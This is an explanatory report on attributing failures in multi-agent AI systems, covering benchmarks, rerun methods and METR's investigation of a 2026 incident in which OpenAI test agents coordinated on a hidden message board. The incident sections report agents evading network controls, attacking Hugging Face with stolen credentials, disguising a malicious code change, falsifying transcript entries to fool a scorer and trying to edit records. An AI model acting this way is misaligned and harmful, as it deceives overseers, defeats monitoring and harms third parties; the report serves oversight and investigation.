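After a search turns up the $14,000 payment, the company knows that something went wrong but not what to repair. In the next task, which researchers call failure attribution, a person or program uses the record of the failed run to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step. The decisive step is the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

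The definition describes an experiment. To test step t of a run, keep everything before it, replace step t with a correct one, and let the agents continue from there. If the new run succeeds, t belongs to a set D. The decisive step is then

t* = min D,

and the responsible agent is the one that took it. Most methods never carry out this experiment. Instead, a language model reads the log and judges how the corrected run would have ended.

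### Three candidates in the pump order

The manager wrote "at most $10,000", A changed this to "about $10,000", C quoted $14,000, and B accepted. Suppose B had also told C the budget when it asked for the quote, so C knew its price was too high.

| Question | Agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the earliest error? | A | It changed the limit before any other agent acted |
| Who had the last chance to stop the overspend? | B | No money would have moved without B's payment |
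| Whose correction would have been enough to get the pumps within budget? | C | If no other supplier is cheaper, only a lower quote from C would do |

If B would have respected an exact limit, A's message is the decisive step under the definition. If B would have paid $14,000 anyway, correcting A's message would not have changed the outcome, and the decisive step is B's acceptance. Reviewers can't tell from the log which is true, because B never received an exact limit.

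The answer also depends on what counts as success. If the company only wanted to avoid overspending, correcting B would always have worked. If it needed the pumps for $10,000 or less, correcting A or B might have left it with no pumps. C's quote may not have been a mistake, since a supplier is free to charge more than a customer wants to pay, and in that case the run has no decisive step.

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) set aside 12 of 100 failed runs because the agents' behaviour had not caused the failure. A method that always names an agent would have been wrong about all 12.

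### The Who&When benchmark

Most of this research builds on Who&When, which Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs in which human experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Software assembled the teams of agents in 126 of the runs, and people designed the team used in the other 58.

The benchmark came with three simple methods. In the first, a model reads the whole log at once and names an agent and a step. In step-by-step reading, the model reads from the beginning and stops when it finds the decisive error. In binary search, the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then splits that half, and so on.

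Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, tested these methods and their own on three newer models. The results below are for GLM-5.2.

| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

Naming the agent is easier than naming the step because a run has only a few agents and many steps. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports step accuracy well below agent accuracy for every method compared. A prediction that is a few steps off can still help a reviewer who reads the nearby messages, although in a short log three steps either way may cover much of the run. Errors can be much larger in long logs. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found that many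 of a small model's predictions were more than 30 steps from the correct step.

Binary search needs only seven decisions for a log of 128 steps, but one wrong decision discards the half that contains the error. If each decision is right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all seven are right only 48 per cent of the time (0.9⁷). In the pump order, A's handover is in the first four messages, while the $14,000 quote and the acceptance are in the last four. A model looking for signs of a problem could easily choose the second half, and the rest of the search would then exclude A's wording.

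DeFA does better partly because it maps which steps used which earlier information. In one run, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. It retrieved a correct table at step 12, but another agent overlooked one film at step 16, so the answer at step 19 was five instead of six. DeFA traced the information through these steps and correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

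*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) also checks whether each agent used its source faithfully. This separates an agent that introduces an error from one that passes it on. In the pump order, A misstated the manager's instruction, whereas B accepted A's wording. The method found the exact step in 54.0 per cent of the Who&When runs with automatically assembled teams and 31.0 per cent of the others. Across four sets of runs, the checks improved on the map of dependencies alone by only 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points. On Who&When, 11.9 per cent of flagged decisions were the decisive step, compared with 5.2 per cent of other decisions. A flagged handover is therefore worth reading but is weak evidence of blame.

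People don't always agree on what caused a failure. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had three annotators read each of 486 failed runs, and at least two of them agreed on 98.2 per cent of the customer-service runs and 91.9 per cent of the much longer coding runs. That is reassuring, although two out of three is a fairly lenient standard. The important errors in these runs often came in the middle or later, whereas *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) reports that those in Who&When tend to come early. A method that has learned to pick early steps may therefore do worse on other data.

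### Why planted errors are easier to find

Marking runs by hand is slow, so newer benchmarks plant the errors. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserting an error and letting the agents continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark includes only runs in which the error turned success into failure, so the cause is known in advance.

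Scores on these runs are much higher. DeFA found the exact step in 80.3 per cent of a sample of 300, though the same model already achieved 69.7 per cent when given the whole log at once. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 90.9 per cent on all 6,257 text runs with a simple program that compares the wording of different steps. But on TraceElephant, a set of 218 naturally occurring failures, the same method found the right step only 27.1 per cent of the time. It had far fewer examples to learn from in that set, which may explain part of the fall.

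Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found another explanation. They trained a classifier to judge each step without access to the rest of the run. In two of the systems in *Who&When Pro*, it picked out the planted error in 95 to 100 per cent of runs. It can't have compared the step with earlier ones, which an investigator would need to do to notice that "at most" had become "about". In one system, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the planted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was correct 99.7 per cent of the time.

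Models trained on those runs learned the shortcut. They scored at least 99.7 per cent, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. Models not trained on those runs lost at most 9 points.

On another benchmark, a program that read one turn at a time found 65.7 per cent of planted errors and 20.0 per cent of natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1 per cent of the planted errors and 54.5 per cent of the natural ones. A company that chose between them by their scores on planted errors would have picked the wrong tool for most real investigations. For natural failures, the published results suggest that the better methods find the exact step about half the time, and less often in long runs.

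### Running the task again with one change

A mistake can appear in a failed run without having caused the failure. If A often writes "about" and most of those orders still come in under budget, that wording may not explain why this one went over. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a claim about cause therefore needs a rerun, or at least a method validated against reruns. The investigator restores the run to the moment before the suspect step, changes only that step and lets the agents continue. For the pump order, this means sending B the words "at most $10,000" and seeing whether it still accepts $14,000.

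An investigator can also change the source of a message but keep its wording. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and presented it as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The models then corrected it openly 23 to 93 percentage points more often. A similar test could show whether B would have questioned the budget if it had come from someone other than A.

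One rerun isn't enough, because models usually choose their words partly at random. If B refuses the quote after the correction, it might also have refused it in a rerun without the correction. The investigator has to run both versions many times. Let p₁ be the share of corrected runs that stay within budget and p₀ the share of unchanged runs that do. The effect of the correction is p₁ − p₀, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about

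1.96 √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)) / n]

for n runs of each version. If 18 of 20 corrected runs and 6 of 20 unchanged runs stay within budget, the effect is 60 percentage points, plus or minus 24. This would be strong evidence that A's wording mattered. An effect of 10 points, from 50 to 60 per cent, would need about 190 runs of each version to stand out from chance.

Setting a fixed random seed, a number meant to make a model repeat its choices, may not work. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, it repeated none of four answers, while a model on a server they controlled repeated all 34. Four answers is a very small sample, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp also cite research showing that models can vary from run to run even at settings meant to remove randomness.

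The agents' environment is just as hard to restore. In another test, Pakhomov and Nijkamp used a scripted agent instead of a language model and saved a simulated task at 24 points. The restored copies had the same hashes as the saved ones, but the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20 per cent of the time. Five copies restored from the same point always agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The saved files did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. When the researchers saved that position too, all the differences disappeared.

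The final result was the same in every case because the scripted agent kept trying until it succeeded. The test therefore shows that an apparently perfect copy can behave differently, but not that these differences would lead an investigator to blame the wrong agent.

A real purchase is also harder to rerun because B needs a supplier to talk to, and C may quote a different price today. The investigator could give B the replies that C sent originally, but they only make sense if B asks the same questions. If B is given an exact limit, it might start to bargain, and the record contains no replies from C to that.

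If the provider has withdrawn B's model, nobody outside the provider can repeat the experiment. Rerunning it with a newer model may not show what the old one would have done, since the newer model might stay within a limit that the old one would have exceeded. A company that runs open-weight models can keep a copy, but a customer of a hosted model has to investigate before the provider retires it.

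Researchers can also use reruns to train a model that then works from logs alone. *AgenTracer* describes using replay and planted faults to label failed runs, then training a small model on the labels. The model did better on Who&When than much larger commercial models.

### Asking the agents to review one another

The agents that did the work can also help find the cause of a failure. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) tested a protocol in which each agent first reviews its own part of the session and notes anything suspicious. The agents then read one another's notes, ask one another questions and vote privately on which component failed. On 121 Who&When runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named the right agent 57.9 per cent of the time with this protocol, compared with 30.6 per cent when a single copy of the model read the whole log.

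The researchers also planted faults in two more demanding systems, a simulated rehabilitation clinic for children and a trading firm with 12 agents. In the clinic, a single reader rarely recognised faults by the doctor agent, which acted first. In each model's 60 trials with such a fault, the single reader gave the complete answer at most twice, compared with 15 times for the agents' vote. The single reader usually blamed an agent that acted later or reported no fault. In the pump order, A's mistake also came early and the damage appeared later.

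Most of the benefit came from agents reviewing the session separately. In the trading test, accuracy fell by 49 percentage points for two of the three models when the agents read one another's notes before voting. Most of the notes mentioned a harmless oddity in the sessions, a data feed with financial results from the future. Many agents then also voted for the analyst who used that feed, and the analyst got as much support as the real culprit. Letting the agents question one another recovered only part of the loss. The version without shared notes or questions beat the single reader in all nine combinations of model and test.

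These tests gave the protocol the number of faulty components in advance, which an investigator normally wouldn't know. In the clinic trials with several faults at once, the full version identified exactly the right set in at most 29 per cent of cases.

For the pump order, A's self-review could work well because A's transcript contains both "at most" and "about". But the buyer can't make C or D take part, and the supplier could instruct C to deny any fault.

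### When only the final text survives

Sometimes reviewers have no log to read or rerun, for example because the company deleted the transcripts after someone pasted the agents' joint report into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes implicit execution tracing, the technique used in the experiments without logs mentioned earlier.

Each agent has a secret key. Before its model chooses a token, the software uses the key and the last few tokens to make some words slightly more likely and others slightly less so. A reader wouldn't notice. An auditor with a register of all the keys can calculate a score xⱼ(a) for each token j and agent a, which tends to be higher if a wrote the token. A single token reveals almost nothing, so the auditor averages the scores over a window of w tokens:

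f(t, a) = (1/w) Σ xⱼ(a), for j from t to t + w − 1.

The agent with the highest average score probably wrote that passage. A clear change in the scores marks where another agent took over.

In the standard tests, which had four to six agents, the method that used keys to plant a signal in the text assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. A method that planted no signal and compared the text with a profile of each agent assigned 72.9% to 76.6% correctly. The keys therefore added 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the number of agents and how they worked together. They had no clear effect on the quality of the answers in two mathematics tests.

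Knowing which agent wrote a passage is not enough to determine which agent caused an outcome. Nian and colleagues removed the agents' names from Who&When transcripts and retested the three simple attribution methods. Without the signal, the methods identified the responsible agent at most 4.2 per cent of the time. With it, they were right 21.5 to 24.5 per cent of the time, compared with 33.1 to 54.2 per cent with the original names. Most of the Who&When runs that Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used had three agents, so a random guess from a list of participants would have been right about a third of the time. The signal improves attribution when names are missing, but accuracy remains far too low to justify blaming an agent.

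The method also requires cooperation in advance. Every operator has to use the keys while its agents write, and the auditor has to hold the register. The software must be able to adjust the model's word selection, which a hosted service may not allow. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and Nian and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could forge it.

Even a perfect version might not help the pump buyer. If the only surviving text is B's "order placed", the auditor could at most confirm that B wrote it, because the text doesn't include A's handover. Three or four tokens would also be too few for a statistical test.

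### Responsibility in law and harm with no single culprit

If reruns proved that A's wording led to the overspend, the buyer's engineers would know what to repair, but A can't repay $4,000. Who bears the loss depends on the contract, on whether B had authority to commit the company (which delegation records could show) and on liability law, the subject of *Who must keep records and who may inspect them*. C's quote was also a cause, since the overspend wouldn't have happened without it, but the supplier may owe nothing.

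More than one agent can be causally responsible for an outcome. If correcting either A's step or B's would have prevented the overspend, both steps are in D, and A is responsible under the definition only because it acted first. A company that fixed only A would still have B, which treats $14,000 as "about $10,000".

In other cases D is empty because no single correction would have changed the result. In the earlier example, 500 agents retry a request together and bring down a website. Suppose the site can handle 400 requests at once. Each agent's request is reasonable, and if one agent holds back, the other 499 requests still bring the site down. At least 100 agents would have to hold back to prevent the failure.

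The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, gives one way to divide the causal contribution. If an investigator corrected the agents one at a time in a random order, each agent's share would be the probability that its correction is the one that prevents the harm. In the website example, each agent's share is 1/500. In the pump order, A and B get half each if either correction is enough, while B gets everything if it would have overspent regardless. Calculating the shares exactly may require the outcome for every combination of corrections. Ten agents have 1,024 combinations, and each may need many reruns. The shares also don't measure fault, since each of the 500 agents gets one despite doing nothing unreasonable.

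Agents can also cause one another's failures through the work they leave behind. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a test in which coding agents fixed a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9 per cent of the bugs when researchers restored the software to a correct state before each one, but only 36.5 per cent when they had to continue from the state earlier work had left. That inherited state accounted for 48 per cent of the later failures. A reviewer who blamed whichever agent failed would often have missed a cause earlier in the record.

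For harm of this kind, looking for a missing rule is often more useful than looking for a culprit. A limit on total requests from all 500 agents would have kept the website running, and an investigator could test such a limit without deciding which agent was to blame.

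## An investigation of 70,000 agent messages

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart during security tests exchanged messages on a board they had improvised. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, then used the surviving records to try to work out which agents had written which messages, when and why.

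### Three investigators and six days

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29, and OpenAI (2026) announced the assessment the same day, saying it would inform the company's own report.

The agreement listed seven questions, including which models took part, how they collaborated and whether they hid their actions. It left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how OpenAI ran its own investigation. OpenAI also set the period, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data the investigators saw came from July 7 or later.

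OpenAI had planned one visit of two days, but it invited the investigators back twice.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators learned |
|---|---|---|
| July 30–31 | About 80, later 285 | Little with confidence, because a full copy of the board arrived late on the last day |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | Most of the agents' activity was missing from these transcripts |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | Who had written nearly every message they sampled, and that some transcripts contained false entries |

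They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its model GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the data. METR estimates that this use was worth about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI also raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

The investigators needed this because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one transcript and 130,000 hours to read them all. At the higher speed limit, models could in principle read the whole set in under seven minutes. Checking the models' analysis took much longer because it ran to well over a thousand pages.

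### From 1.2 million entries to 70,000 messages

The copy of the board came from one part of a software-package store and held about 20 million files and folders. The agents had started their messages with the same two letters, so a text search for those letters narrowed the files and folders to 1.2 million. With help from an OpenAI researcher, the investigators also examined the other 18.8 million, which didn't look like deliberate communication.

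Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files, because an agent had to split a file into many short entries to post it.

| Kind of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| File fragments | 1,048,169 |
| Information and ideas | 37,597 |
| Questions and requests | 19,327 |
| Results | 6,753 |
| Coordination | 3,854 |
| Automated logs | 3,146 |
| Unclassified | 81,751 |

The fragments belonged to 5,855 identified files, an average of 179 fragments each. The investigators decoded 4,489 of the files but ran or inspected far fewer. Together, the files and the five kinds of message in the table come to about 76,500, so METR's figure of "over 70,000" messages and files is conservative. Using the number of entries instead would have overstated the size of the conversation about sixteenfold.

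Simple text rules did this sorting. Analysis agents, which were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol directed by the investigators, wrote most of the rules. The investigators checked samples but not every rule.

### Matching messages with their writers and readers

Many of the messages were in shorthand that made little sense without context. One word kept appearing on the board, and the investigators at first thought it referred to a phase of some project. On their third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to many others. They had also been unsure whether each name on the board always belonged to the same agent, and had to match messages with transcripts to confirm that it usually did.

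To match messages on a large scale, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol go through every transcript in sections. For each section, the model listed the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read and acted on. It summarised what each message meant in context and noted details that could identify it. The investigators then used these details to match messages written in one transcript with the points where they were read in another. In the pump order, the same method would match A's handover with B's reading of it, and a reviewer would see the manager's "at most" just before A wrote "about".

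This produced a collection of about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, more than the board contained. METR thinks 2 to 10 per cent may be duplicates that the matching failed to join, and a larger share may be messages that agents tried to post but couldn't. The collection is therefore more useful for interpreting messages than for counting them.

A second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted the messages into 56 kinds of work. Terra was unreliable at separating attempts to alter transcripts from attempts to trick the tests' scoring program, so the investigators merged the two groups. They did this analysis at the last minute and couldn't check how much of the surrounding context Terra had seen.

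### How complete the transcripts were

A collection built from transcripts can't reveal that a transcript is missing. To test for that, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board, excluding files, and had an analysis agent search every transcript for the action that wrote each one.

They first did this on the second visit. Fifteen of the sampled messages were about the attack, and the agent found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more closely and found six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. OpenAI had selected those transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and that search evidently missed most of the agents involved.

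For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied every transcript from the relevant tests that mentioned the board. The investigators drew another 100 messages, and the analysis agent found the exact action behind 93 of them. It found the likely writer of six more, mostly where the transcript ended too early or a system reset had erased the passage. It could not find a writer for the last one.

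From this, METR concludes that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity during the week, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90 per cent of it. The sample supports the first figure slightly less firmly than "well over" suggests, because when 99 of 100 random messages have a known writer, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 94.6 per cent to almost 100. Any wrong matches by the analysis agent would also count as successes.

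Even so, this test was probably the most useful step in the investigation. Before it, the investigators had been very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was, and the test showed both them and OpenAI that they were working from a minority of the evidence. It can work wherever messages are recorded both on a shared channel and in the sender's transcript. The pump buyer could take 100 messages from its suppliers' copies and count how many appear in its own agents' transcripts.

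The estimate applies only to the main board. Agents also left messages elsewhere in the package store and exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board carried at least 95 per cent of the unsanctioned communication within the store. That figure was consistent with what the investigators had seen, but they did not check it carefully.

### Reconstructing the missing times

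Each transcript came with an approximate start and end time but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. However, agents had sometimes looked at a clock, for example by asking their computer for the date, and the answer was in the transcript. The investigators used these moments as fixed points and spread the entries between them evenly. If an agent saw the time t₁ and later t₂, and the second reading came n entries after the first, then entry k after the first reading gets the estimated time

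t₁ + (k/n)(t₂ − t₁).

Suppose an agent saw the clock at 14:00 and again 20 entries later at 14:10. Spacing the entries evenly puts the fifth at 14:02:30. If the fourth was a command that took eight minutes to run, this estimate is about six minutes too early.

The investigators tested the method by hiding one known time and estimating it from the others. Across about 139,000 such cases, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. Most of these cases were easy because known times tend to come in clusters.

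So they also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. For the ten that happened when the agent had seen a clock, the investigators' times were right to within seconds. For the other ten, which fell between such moments, their estimates were right to within a few minutes. This is reassuring, but ten accurate estimates don't rule out many bad ones. Even if a quarter of all the in-between estimates were badly wrong, a sample of ten would contain no bad ones about 6 per cent of the time.

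These times are accurate enough to follow the incident hour by hour, but they are often too rough to show which of two agents acted first when they acted within a few minutes of each other. Failure attribution depends on that order. In one example of a doubtful date from METR, a transcript seemed to contain a falsified entry from before the board existed. The investigators suspect that the time was wrong, the transcript was out of order, or the entry was not false.

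### Missing and false records

Agents had used an earlier board, which OpenAI's staff took out of service on July 6 when they replaced the package store with a fresh copy. OpenAI told the investigators that this had erased all the messages, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. But OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the company preserved the old store's storage, and it quotes a message an agent left there in May. At least part of the earlier board therefore seems to have survived, although the investigators never saw it.

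The later board could also have changed before OpenAI copied it on July 20. By July 19, agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran the store, so they could probably have deleted or edited messages. The investigators found only failed attempts to do this, but they had no transcripts from those last days.

Most of the transcripts are missing some of the agent's activity. System resets erased recent passages, and an unknown share of transcripts stop too early. METR separately estimates that resets removed 3 to 4 per cent of what the agents did after finding the board.

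False entries are a more serious problem for anyone who relies on transcripts. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or just over 7 per cent, an agent had made a tool call appear to do something other than what it did, or altered the result. The agents did this to fool an automated scorer that they believed would check their transcripts for cheating, but OpenAI used no such scorer in these tests. Every false entry the investigators found was a small experiment and easy to recognise, but more skilful falsification would be harder to find. Their search also missed some cases they knew about from other work, so the true share is probably higher.

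A hash chain would not have exposed these entries, because they were false before the recorder received them. Reviewers usually have to check an agent's words against its actions, but here the agents' written reasoning helped show that the record of actions was wrong. In one case, the agent wrote that the false output had appeared as planned. Agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer that could read the whole transcript would have seen it too.

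OpenAI writes that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's statement can be true only if those logs are a different record from the transcripts METR received. Neither report addresses the discrepancy, because the two organisations published on the same day and METR had not seen OpenAI's text beforehand.

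### Analysis agents that sympathised with their subjects

The investigators ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to alert a person. In each search, GPT-5.6 Sol picked out relevant entries and rated their importance. Other copies of the model read the highest-rated examples and some random ones, then wrote their conclusions. The investigators themselves read many messages on the board, as well as selected parts of transcripts, most of which an analysis agent had pointed out.

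These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that other errors remain, and believes a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of them. The investigators had no time to read much of the analysis from several of the searches.

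The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to look again, it replied that the first analysis agent might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since the other agents on the board had approved it.

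GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident. It made up about 5 per cent of the agents, and a model that OpenAI used only for research made up the rest. The investigators found no sign that Sol had lied in its analysis, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had. They also point out that reading about agents that worked together against the rules might make a model more inclined to do the same. If a model from another company had reread a sample of the transcripts, its disagreements with Sol would have given some measure of the bias. Changing the instructions helped somewhat.

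Some findings are therefore much more certain than others. The volume of messages comes from counting entries, and OpenAI had independently repeated the test used to match writers on the earlier data. The figure of 700 attackers depends on Sol's judgement of what counted as taking part. The agents' motives are less certain still. An analysis agent reported that 97 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour showed interest in learning how the tests were scored, but the investigators had no time to check its labels carefully. They also could not rerun the agents with one message removed to see whether they would still have joined, because OpenAI had deactivated the main model and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

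Some of the most reassuring findings depend on what the searches did not find. The search for agents that considered alerting a person returned ten results, but only three to six were real, and none of those agents alerted anyone. The searches also found very little reasoning about deceiving people, as opposed to deceiving automated checks. If the model tends to excuse deception, some of this reasoning could be missing from the results. OpenAI's researchers had formed a similar impression from their own work, which gives this finding some further support.

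### What OpenAI's monitoring missed

OpenAI published its own account on August 26, alongside METR's. It covers the months before the attack, which METR mostly could not examine, and describes several earlier warnings.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | None described |
| June 27 | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network, and staff traced this to a test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
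| July 5 | After the package store failed, staff found that an intruder had administrator access to it | OpenAI replaced the store and resumed tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that the company not only missed signs but also failed to act on signs that it had. Staff had seen agents using a message board more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began in earnest on July 11. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents were using the board by June 26 to share ways around the network controls. If anyone had read the messages when the alert came a day later, they would have had a strong reason to stop the test. OpenAI concedes that in early July, the leaders responsible for incidents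 did not realise that the board existed or that communication between the agents mattered.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI was already monitoring agents' written reasoning, but mainly when its staff used them for coding. It has since extended this to training and testing, and aims to cover every task in which a model can use tools. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, by contrast, a test continued after staff had confirmed what its agents were doing.

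The company is also building tools to stop all tests of a given type at once. Under a new procedure for reporting misconduct by models, unauthorised coordination between agents can be a reason to escalate. METR could not assess OpenAI's replay of the incident with its new monitors, described earlier, because the agreed questions did not cover safeguards.

OpenAI also reviewed millions of recorded runs to learn how the behaviour had developed. It found that some models had occasionally improvised ways to communicate during training, and that training had then reinforced this. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant while the more serious kinds rose sharply. Impossible tasks also contributed. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.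 These explanations are plausible, but they come from the company that trained the models, and the outside investigators were not allowed to investigate the causes.

The two accounts don't always agree on simple facts. METR describes an agent that found two working Hugging Face credentials on July 10, while OpenAI gives the number as 14. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) also notes that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. METR summarises those instructions, which told agents to use only the intended method, but outside readers can't check whether the original wording encouraged anything else.

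### The dispute over independence

OpenAI had a lot of control over the outside review. It set the period, agreed on the questions with the investigators, and could remove any information that was not already public. The investigators' private version had over 100 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30, so they had to paraphrase the others. OpenAI also commented on the emphasis and tone of the drafts, and the investigators made some changes in response. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

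Although METR refused payment, it still depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It acknowledges that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, told OpenAI in a letter that giving "hand-picked investigators" six days of supervised access was not the same as releasing the information to the public. He also objected that the period was too short and that the investigators could not see everything the models had written. Common Dreams quotes Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, who want a federal body modelled on the US agency that investigates air crashes. It could compel companies to hand over documents and their staff to testify, and could still bring in experts such as METR. The next section,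 *Who must keep records and who may inspect them*, discusses such proposals.

An article in Fortune (2026) argued that the public knew of this and similar incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. That claim is too strong for the attack itself, which Hugging Face noticed and announced before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face later found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence, so it might have identified OpenAI without a confession. The claim is much more convincing for the message board, because Hugging Face had no access to the agents' transcripts or to most of their messages to one another.

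METR said the investigation set "an excellent precedent". OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts before finishing its own inquiry, and Platformer notes that nothing required OpenAI to make so much detail public. But METR does not think occasional invitations are enough. The Decoder reports that METR had already called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation.

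How the investigators obtained their data gives some support to both sides. On August 3, they asked for a broader set of transcripts but offered to continue without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose to continue, saying that collecting the data would take substantial additional time. In the next draft, the investigators wrote that they probably had only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI then confirmed this with its own test and supplied a nearly complete set on August 15. Cooperation worked, partly because the alternative was a published report with an embarrassing gap, but a company that cared less about its reputation could have refused.

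An investigator with legal powers could have demanded that set on the first day, along with the storage from the old board and the training records. Those powers would not have restored the passages lost in resets or made the analysis agents more reliable, and they can't recover a kind of evidence that a company has stopped producing. Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, warned OpenAI in September that changes it appeared to be making could make the same investigation harder in future, and called for mandatory independent audits. The investigators had relied on transcripts containing the agents' full reasoning, and an auditor of later models may have less of that reasoning to read.

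## Who must keep records and who may inspect them

METR could inspect only what OpenAI agreed to show it. In US securities markets, by contrast, exchanges and brokers must report what happens to every order for shares and listed options, and regulators can search the reports in one database. This reporting system is the closest working precedent for compulsory records of how automated agents interact. It also shows how long such a system can take to build and how much it can cost.

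### A crash that took five months to reconstruct

In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Trading programs caused much of it. Chilton (2010), a commissioner of the CFTC, the US futures regulator, said in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". Buyers were already becoming scarce when one firm's program began to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth over $4 billion. Traders who profit from price differences then spread the disruption to other markets within minutes.

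Varma (2010) explains in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* that the program aimed to account for 9 per cent of trading. If 100,000 contracts are traded in some period, such a program sells 9,000. If panic doubles the volume, the program sells 18,000, and a program that ignores prices will do so however far they have fallen.

The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) lists preliminary findings dated May 18 and a full reconstruction dated September 30, almost five months after the crash. Varma still found the reconstruction superficial, so a long investigation doesn't guarantee a convincing explanation.

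In its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, describes the records available before the reform. These records came from many sources, often had no common fields to link them, and were slow and error-prone to combine. The main system for requesting data from brokers, which is still running, covers only completed trades. It therefore reveals little about spoofing, in which a trader places orders to mislead others and cancels them before they are filled. A log of the pump buyer's payments would similarly omit the quote and the changed limit.

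WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts the Consolidated Audit Trail Rule* reports that the 2010 flash crash helped persuade the SEC that its data systems were "outdated and inadequate". In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build a Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The exchanges and FINRA declared it fully implemented in July 2024.

### How the audit trail joins orders

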